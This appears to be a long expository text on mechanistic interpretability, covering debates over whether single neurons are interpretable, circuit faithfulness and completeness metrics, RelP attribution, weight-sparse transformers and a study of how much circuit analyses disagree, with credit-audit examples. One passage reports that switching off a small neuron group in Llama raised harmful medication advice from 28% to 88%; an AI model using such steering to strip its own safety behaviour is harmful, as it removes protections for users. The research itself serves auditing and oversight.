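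In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. This is probably because text itself has a lot of structure. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a direction for "bank" in a model that can't predict anything. A clear description and a good score are therefore not evidence that the model uses the feature, or even that training produced it. Anyone who relies on such scores should compare them with scores from an untrained copy of the model, and the same control makes sense for descriptions of neurons.

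### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, rejected its main conclusion on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition and that most neurons have one job. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so benefits if buyers believe models are easy to interpret.

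A later interpretation of neuron 4e:55 is that it detects V shapes. A cat's pointed face forms a V, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after spending thousands of hours studying the model.

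The V explains more than "cats and cars" does, since that label gives no reason to expect the pool table. But the 2020 article explicitly ruled out a shared feature. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars and that the V is what they share, so "V shape" may be too broad a description. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain Vs, and on photographs of cats and cars at angles that hide the V, would show how much of the activation the shape accounts for.

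Cammarata also re-examines the car signal that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. In the toy network above, superposition works only because a later layer recovers each feature from the combination of a and b. In InceptionV1, Cammarata writes, nothing recovers "car" from the dog neurons, and the signal was part of ordinary processing, as when cars and dogs share a pose. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of the kind that *Zoom In* described. If Cammarata is right, the standard real-world example of superposition does not show superposition, though it could still exist elsewhere.

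The essay's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions out of its original one as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This neuron would look polysemantic to someone who saw it only after training.

The strongest experiment is on InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers. Versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions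 had separate neurons for particular cars. The superposition theory would instead predict that neurons in smaller versions mix more unrelated things, because there is less space. But these results come from retrained models, and an auditor has to examine the model that the bank actually uses.

For language models, there are only estimates so far. A neuron's value can move in a positive or negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

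### From 1.7% to 90%

Press reports compared these figures with the 1.7% that OpenAI's project had reported for GPT-2 XL in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and thinks well of the essay, points out that the figures measure different things. The 1.7% depended on how well GPT-4's descriptions predicted activations, while the newer figures count neurons that the people and AI tools examining them judged to have one main function. A neuron can easily meet the second standard and still lack a description that predicts its activations well.

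The GPT-2 XL figure is more informative because it concerns the same network as the 1.7%. The rise must therefore come from better tools, a looser criterion or both, rather than from a better-built model. Sampling error is minor, at about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the share that appear to have a single job. If 90% of poles have one job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one job in each direction, and even those may have two jobs in total. The toy network uses superposition, yet three of its four poles have a single job when features occur one at a time. Only the negative side of neuron a responds to two features. Two neurons are too few to show what a large network would score, but they do show that a high share of single-job poles does not rule out superposition.

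The remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, and 2–4% of those is roughly 65,000 to 130,000. A developer who says that no neuron responds to ethnicity would have to account for these remaining poles too.

### What counts as one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one.

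The essay's examples show how hard it is to tell whether a neuron has one meaning or several. One neuron is active for the Titanic and, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines, and it often detects that the word "boat" comes next. This could count as one meaning or three. Cammarata found another neuron that was active mostly on "pr" but also on Base64 strings, which look like random characters. When decoded, the strings contained "pr" words. This is a good reason not to call a neuron polysemantic too soon.

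The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because almost any list has something in common if people search long enough. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic essay on Cammarata's work, imagines a neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and then explains that all of them are made in Italy. Such a link is useful only if it correctly predicts new cases, for example that Italian ceramic tiles activate the neuron and German sports cars do not.

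Cammarata replies that no single score matters much and that the important question is why things share a neuron. In this view, offshoots that are related within the network are much less worrying than arbitrary mixtures. That may be true for a scientist who wants to understand the network, but for a bank the related offshoots can be more worrying, because indirect discrimination works through related things. Suppose a neuron mainly detects poor districts, and during training it grew an offshoot for surnames common among the people who live there. By the essay's standard, it would have one main job with a small related offshoot, but that offshoot is what the auditor is looking for.

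Other critics objected to how people received the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that more than 99.99% of what happens inside a leading model is still unexplained and that the essay misleads outsiders about the state of the field. According to one second-hand summary, Gao thought the work was fine, while colleagues elsewhere called it historic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, answered with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky is only slightly less worried than before.

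### Goodfire's tests

Goodfire published its more substantial reply, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested neurons in the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They avoided the argument about related meanings by sorting each neuron's activations by what the neuron does in the network. For each activation, they traced which earlier units caused it and which later units used it, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They conceded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

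They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Predicted activations replaced the real ones where the neuron was strongly active. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
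- The agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much better than reading a list of top examples, and the last one is impressive. A description that lets someone write text that sets a record for activating the neuron has captured something that activates it, but may not have captured everything. Random text is an easy comparison, because the description "military words" can separate army reports from recipes without showing whether the neuron is active on "navy". The results come closer to meeting Gao's standard for a sufficient condition than for a necessary one.

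An independent study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, supports part of the claim. It examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. Its automatic description, which is based on inputs, doesn't mention John. Anyone counting a neuron's functions therefore first needs to say whether they are judging by its inputs or its output.

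The researchers' choice of texts also matters. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before, and wants tests on gibberish, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safety training. Risk reviews are usually about inputs like these.

### Weak activations

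"One main job" mostly refers to a neuron's strong activations. Cammarata says the share of single-job neurons depends heavily on how weak an activation one counts. In small samples that counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

Ignoring weak activations would be reasonable if they had no effect, which Tigges and colleagues tested by switching them off. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP block contains many small groups of neurons and a router picks a few groups for each token. Of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, they kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

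They call this effect modest, but Bushnaq's warning about small-looking changes in loss applies too. The figure is also an average. If the normal loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. The same average would result if the ablation did nothing on 99% of tokens and raised the loss by 5.8 on the other 1%, which would make the right token about 330 times less likely there. Nothing suggests the damage was so concentrated, but the average can't rule it out, and a behaviour that matters in a risk review may well occur on fewer than 1% of tokens.

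The anonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families (models without a router) they tested. They note that Goodfire's ablation had left out one group of neurons that is always on. With that group included, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

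So larger models are proportionally sparser but still harder to check completely. An explanation of one ordinary prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model might have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. Explanations of narrow tasks may need to cover far fewer, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE features.

Weak activations can be examined directly. *Curve Detectors*, an early example with Cammarata as lead author, studied InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves. It sorted images by how strongly they activated a neuron and classified examples at every level. The weak ones showed edges and angles, which are a natural extension of curves, and the article concludes that any other function would have to be rare. An auditor could use the same procedure on the neurons the audit relies on, with loan applications in place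 of photographs. The auditor would still need to put a number on "rare", because a sample of 300 weak activations with no surprises is compatible with a second function in up to about 1% of all weak activations.

### Combinations of neurons

Even a perfect description of every neuron might not reveal what the model does. Suppose a credit model has two neurons, each with a single meaning. Neuron p is 1 if the applicant has had a career break, and neuron q is 1 if the applicant went to a women's college. The score is 3 − p − q, and the bank lends if the score is above 1.5. Applicants with only one of these attributes score 2 and get the loan. Applicants with both score 1, and the bank refuses them. Both descriptions are correct and complete, but no neuron stands for "women with career breaks". The rule an auditor would care about comes from combining the two neurons' values and applying a threshold.

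According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda makes this objection by suggesting that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. HeadTopics reports that Nanda therefore wants explanations of how neurons connect into circuits. Goodfire does not really dispute this. Tigges and colleagues use circuits to define a neuron's modes, and Cammarata expects the network to become easier to explain as more neurons are explained, because each one limits what its neighbours can be doing. On this view, it may be easier to map the whole network than to search for something as vague as "deception". Cammarata calls it highly speculative to hope that this could be most of what interpretability needs.

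The practical difficulty is the number of combinations. The 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread out in this way. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They started with a known fact and worked back to the neurons. An auditor of the credit model can do the same by varying career breaks and colleges together in otherwise identical applications. The refusals appear when both are present, and the auditor can then ablate p and q on those applications to confirm that the two neurons produce the refusals.

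## A neuron-level account of how Llama names a state capital

Researchers find a circuit by working back from a known answer to the neurons that produced it. Many build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead, because they believe that single neurons are too tangled to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University, makes the strongest technical case against this belief. They found that neurons give circuits about as small as autoencoder features do, without the need to train and trust a second network. Their main example traces how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers a question about Dallas with "Austin".

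### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit consists of nodes and the connections between them. Here a node is one neuron at one token, so a neuron that matters at two words counts twice. The test uses some measure m of the model's output, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Write m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) for the model with every node ablated, m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(C̄) for the model with only the circuit ablated. Then:

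Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

An auditor needs to know both faithfulness and completeness, as the small network with output min(1, h₁ + h₂) shows. Suppose both neurons equal 1 and ablating a neuron sets it to 0. A circuit made of h₁ alone still outputs 1, so its faithfulness is 1. But ablating h₁ leaves h₂, which also produces 1, so its completeness is 1 as well. A developer who deleted this circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour would leave the behaviour unchanged.

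Real models also have more than one route to the same word. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Fourteen of the circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11 cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less when ablated. For some prompts much of the probability survived, so the model must have had other routes.

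Faithfulness can also exceed 1, a sign that the circuit is missing something. This happens when the neurons outside the circuit have a net negative effect on the answer. For example, in the network with output h₁ − h₂, at x = 2, the circuit h₁ alone outputs 2 instead of 1, so its faithfulness is 2.

### Inside the block or at its exit

Earlier comparisons with SAEs often treated the entries of an MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden neurons, before the block mixes them into that output, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

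Their explanation is a sensible hypothesis. A nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, so training may tend to align useful quantities with single neurons. The block applies no such function to the entries of its output. One neuron's contribution can also spread over all 4,096 entries of Llama's residual stream, so a circuit may need thousands of output entries to capture it.

The attribution scores fit this account. Scores for activations were more spread out and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons covered more of the effect. If an older paper reports that neurons did worse than SAE features, an auditor should check which of the two sets of numbers the researchers tested.

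### RelP: freeze the model, then take one gradient

To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues first used a version of integrated gradients. Let v be a neuron's activation on the actual sentence and v′ its activation on a contrasting sentence. Then:

IG = (v − v′) · (average of ∂m/∂v at 10 points between v′ and v)

This needs ten backward passes. RelP needs one:

RelP = (v − v′) · ∂m\*/∂v

Here m\* is the same measure, computed by a copy of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen. Freezing replaces each step with multiplication by the number that step applied on this sentence. The attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the multiplier in each neuron's activation function all become constants. The frozen copy gives the same output as the original on this sentence, but its gradients no longer vanish when a nonlinear step saturates.

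In the earlier example, the network's output is min(1, h₁ + h₂). Each neuron is 1, so they sum to 2, which the ceiling reduces to 1. The frozen multiplier is therefore 0.5. With a baseline of zero, each neuron gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two shares add up to the output. The IG formula above gives both neurons 0 because it changes one neuron at a time.

Llama needs one further correction because each of its hidden neurons multiplies two numbers that both come from the residual stream. If those numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but value times gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first and 3 × 2 for the second, a total of 12. The "half rule" therefore halves both attributions. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP then has the summation property (which they, too, call completeness).

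Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, its scores leave out any effect a neuron has on which tokens an attention head attends to. RelP can also miss the effect of changing an input. For the applicant with income 1 and debt 3, the frozen multiplier of h₁ is zero, so income gets no share, just as with an ordinary gradient. The scores can therefore only identify candidate neurons, and Arora and colleagues ran their final tests on the original, unfrozen model.

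*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) developed the method at the same time and compared it with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated with the patching results at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient.

Arora and colleagues also used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to score the connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks in Llama. RelP had no advantage there over a method based on ordinary gradients, and both had an average error of 0.08.

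### "Is" or "are"

Arora and colleagues tested the circuits mainly on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four such tasks, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons, kept the highest-scoring ones, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

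With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE-feature circuits. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 of Llama's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave near-perfect scores on both measures. Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama, they kept their large advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers used zero ablation or left out the contrasting sentences.

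This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can carry a behaviour, but the behaviour is among the simplest in language, and the attention layers kept running normally. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, and a diagram with that many connections is too large for anyone to read.

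### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced how Claude answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and concluded that the model first retrieves Texas and then its capital. Their method replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the blocks with a small number of active features.

The two steps may therefore belong to the replacement and not to the model itself. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that such transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. That error removes steps, whereas the concern here is that the replacement added one, but it shows that a transcoder can match a model's behaviour and still misdescribe its reasoning. A neuron-level account avoids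 this problem because it is based on the model's own parts.

Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each had a RelP score of at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers hand-picked 23 of these neurons whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). These labels are approximate. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron mainly to words ending in "un".

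They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" group did not change it. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

The six groups match the categories from the work on Claude. The match is less striking than Arora and colleagues say, because they knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons based on their descriptions. They also chose one multiplier per group to display, and a multiplier of −4 would push a neuron well outside its normal range. The steering results are stronger evidence than the labels, but they show only that these neurons can change the answer and don't explain the role of the other 234.

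The count excludes twelve other neurons, all of which Arora and colleagues list. They removed these neurons by hand from every circuit in the case studies because the neurons were active on every dataset and at many tokens, and so seemed to provide no information about the task. That is reasonable for studying how the model names capitals. In an audit, though, a neuron that is always active could still shift every applicant's score, so the file should list such exclusions and report what happens when the neurons are ablated.

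### One neuron for "say a capital"

The most impressive single result involves the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079−). Its automatic description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most of the questions, this alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

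They take this as evidence that the model first works out the state and then maps it to a capital. The flip to "Texas" supports the first step. The neuron's role is less certain. It might carry out the second step, or it might only select which kind of word the model outputs when both the state and the capital are available. One way to test this would be to steer the neuron on "What is the largest city in Texas?", since the answer is a city but not the capital.

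Such neurons don't exist for every task. When Arora and colleagues asked for the opposites of words in nine languages, they found no neuron that stood for "opposite" in general, and none that controlled the output language by itself.

In their addition problems, a neuron's description can differ greatly from its role. Neuron L28/N10436− contributes to the answer almost only when a sum ends in 7, but its description mentions years in texts about US presidents. A neuron for sums ending in 1 is described as responding to the word "and" in lists. These descriptions may be accurate for web text, but neither mentions addition.

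Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

### Grouping the neurons automatically

Their follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), addresses both problems. The system it describes records which input tokens drive each neuron in a circuit and which output tokens the neuron promotes. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model then writes the descriptions.

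On the eight groups that people had already assembled for the Texas question, the automatic descriptions predicted the input side about as well as an expert's did (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779, respectively) and the output side better (0.812 and 0.648). However, the system generated 20 candidate descriptions per group and kept the highest-scoring one.

ADAG then sorted the neurons from all the capitals questions into 64 groups, a number the researchers set by hand. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas", the group that seems most specific to the question, cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, but "Austin" remained the top answer. Most groups had little effect when switched off individually.

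A second experiment is closer to a risk review. It used a prompt in which a hurried user with five leftover pills sometimes gets harmful advice from Llama. The table gives the share of 50 responses that a judging model found harmful, when the researchers switched a group off or doubled its activations:

| Group (automatic label) | Neurons | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 28% | 28% |
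| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |

The first two groups are a success. Thirteen neurons prevented most of the harmful answers to this prompt, and the second group suggests that the word "ridiculous" is a trigger, which a developer could check by rewording the prompt.

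The label "medication safety deflection" is misleading. Switching off a group that deflects danger should make harmful answers more common, but they disappeared. Switching off "urgent medication reminders" also removed them, and Arora and colleagues suspect that this second group handles following instructions in general. A developer could present either result, a 0% rate of harmful answers, as a safety fix without having changed anything specific to safety. The starting figure is also uncertain, since earlier work with a different judge had put the same prompt at 5.5%.

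### Do learned features still add anything?

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of the learned features were near copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies made up roughly half of all feature activity. They also reappeared more reliably than the other features when researchers retrained a transcoder.

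Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but clearly harder to interpret across a wider range of activations. Keeping only the most active neurons badly damaged the model's predictions until the researchers trained a small correction. With that correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders.

The gap between transcoder features and neurons was largest on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was active on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases, while the neuron was active on it for almost none. An auditor checking whether a credit model reacts to "women's college" may find no neuron for that phrase, even where a transcoder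 has a feature for it.

### Training a model to be readable

In the credit model, anyone could see that h₂ had an outgoing weight of zero. OpenAI has tried to bring language models closer to being this easy to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained on Python code, with all but the largest weights set to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

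For 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

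Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had looked for is much better evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples it came from, and an auditor could reasonably ask for such a prediction.

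Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each circuit. Some nodes still serve several functions, especially in harder tasks. The team has begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

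The circuits themselves are also in some doubt. The February 2026 online post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but found that the procedure for extracting circuits also achieved a low loss on a nonsense task, so the extraction can partly build a circuit that does the task instead of finding the one the model uses. Nodes could also play different roles in the extracted circuit and in the full model. Gao and colleagues had themselves called mean ablation an imperfect test of faithfulness.

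Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule that reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in its ordinary counterpart, and 0.4% in the small ordinary model Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but even in OpenAI's model, which was built to be interpretable, about 85% of the sampled non-zero weights had no short rule that reliably passed.

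## Does a second analyst reach the same result? 15,840 analyses of one task

Each circuit in the last section depends on how its researchers scored the units, what they put in place of the ones they switched off, and how many they kept. Another competent team could reasonably have chosen differently, and an auditor with only one team's report can't tell whether a second team would have found the same circuit. Ajay Mahale tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* by analysing one behaviour of one model in thousands of defensible ways and comparing the results.

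### One task, seven choices

The behaviour is the one Li and Janson used to compare ablation methods. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The units are the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which are larger than neurons and have 32,491 connections among themselves and to the model's input and output. A circuit is a subset of these connections.

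To find one, an analyst has to choose:

- the quantity against which to score the connections (seven options)
- what replaces a connection's normal signal during ablation (seven)
- which altered sentences supply the replacement (four)
- the metric for judging the circuit (four)
- how well the circuit must do on that metric, which determines its size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of sentences (five)

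Mahale took every option from published software. Two of the seven replacements don't use altered sentences, so the options combine into 18,480 analyses. One scoring option crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale didn't fix the error because the library was part of what the study was testing, so 15,840 analyses remained.

A short program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a developer might file under the EU's AI Act. The main version of the statement classifies the circuit by which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and by whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements. Mahale didn't use a language model to write them, because variation in its output would have mixed with variation between the circuits. The program, the list of analyses and the criteria for success were public before the main run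 began.

### Flip rate and modal share

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If N analyses produce a statement, and n_c of them produce statement c, then:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share is the share of analyses that produce the most common statement.

Suppose ten analysts study the same model. Five report "early layers, distributed", three report "late layers, sparse", and two report "middle layers, sparse". Ten analysts form 45 pairs, of which 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree. The other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. The formula gives the same result: 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90 = 0.69. The modal share is 50%.

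Mahale proposes counting a claim as "filable" only if its modal share reaches 80%, 90% or 95%, depending on how strict the regulator wants to be. Even the 80% standard allows a lot of disagreement. If eight of the ten analysts filed one statement and the other two filed another, 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts, or 36%, would disagree.

The highest possible flip rate rises with the number of available statements, from about 50% with two to about 89% with nine, so a low rate may only mean that the statements are vague.

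### Early layers or late layers

Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the modal share was 41.1%, far below even the loosest standard. The statements were distributed like this:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

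Most distributed circuits point to early layers and most sparse ones to late layers. Differences in circuit size may therefore explain some of the conflict. A small circuit might include only the last steps before the answer, while a large one also includes the many early components that feed those steps.

Mahale's further results support this. When the statement named only the layers and not the size, the flip rate was 57.3%. It fell to 27.1% when Mahale also compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The 27.1% figure is probably the fairest single measure of whether two analysts would place the behaviour in the same part of the model. It is much lower than 73.2%, but still above the 20% limit that Mahale had set in advance.

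The 27.1% is also an average over very different cases. With the full statement, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at every circuit size from 10 to 2,000 connections, and zero at 5,000 and 10,000. The perfect agreement among large circuits means little, because random circuits of 1,000 connections or more touch every head and block in the model, so they also always produce the same statement.

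The circuits themselves overlapped little, with the median pair sharing 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. This figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, again because the circuits differed in size. A third had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A 10-connection circuit and a 10,000-connection circuit can share at most 0.1%, even if the small one lies entirely inside the large one, and about 18% of pairs are of this kind.

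Fixing any one of the seven choices still left most pairs of analysts in disagreement. The metric affected the statement most, but 59.4% of pairs disagreed even with the metric fixed, and more than 70% disagreed when any other choice was fixed instead. Circuit size depended mainly on the combination of replacement and altered sentences, which explained 78.8% of its variation, while the metric explained 0.7%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would standardise the ablation and leave most of the disagreement between statements in place.

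### How far the numbers carry

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so by publication.

The study dropped 52.3% of the analyses because no circuit met the required threshold. The losses varied widely between metrics. Comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit higher if the model does worse without it, lost only 13 of 3,960 analyses. Sufficiency, which scores a circuit higher if it works on its own, lost 78%. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the statements instead of the planned quarter. The 73.2% and 41.1% therefore depend on this mix of metrics.

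The flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one because the library lacks some defensible options, including Li and Janson's optimal ablation. If the missing analyses mostly agreed with the most common statement, adding them would lower the rate.

The results also don't mean that circuit discovery finds nothing. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits disagreed on the full statement, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits.

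Some evidence suggests the problem extends to newer models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, and found that the Llama circuits were less stable. On a task about years, two settings produced circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama that had almost the same error (0.19 and 0.20) but shared only 8.6% of their connections. This instability arises partly because a connection's true effect varies from sentence to sentence. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its average. The fast approximations that most researchers use increased the relative variation.

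### Two correct explanations of one network

More data would reduce this kind of noise, but some disagreements would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a model flags a joint loan application for review if exactly one of the two applicants has signed it. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a signature and 0 for none, and there are four hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
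- h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2·h₄, and the model flags the application if this is above 0.5.

| Signed by | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2·h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First applicant only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second applicant only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

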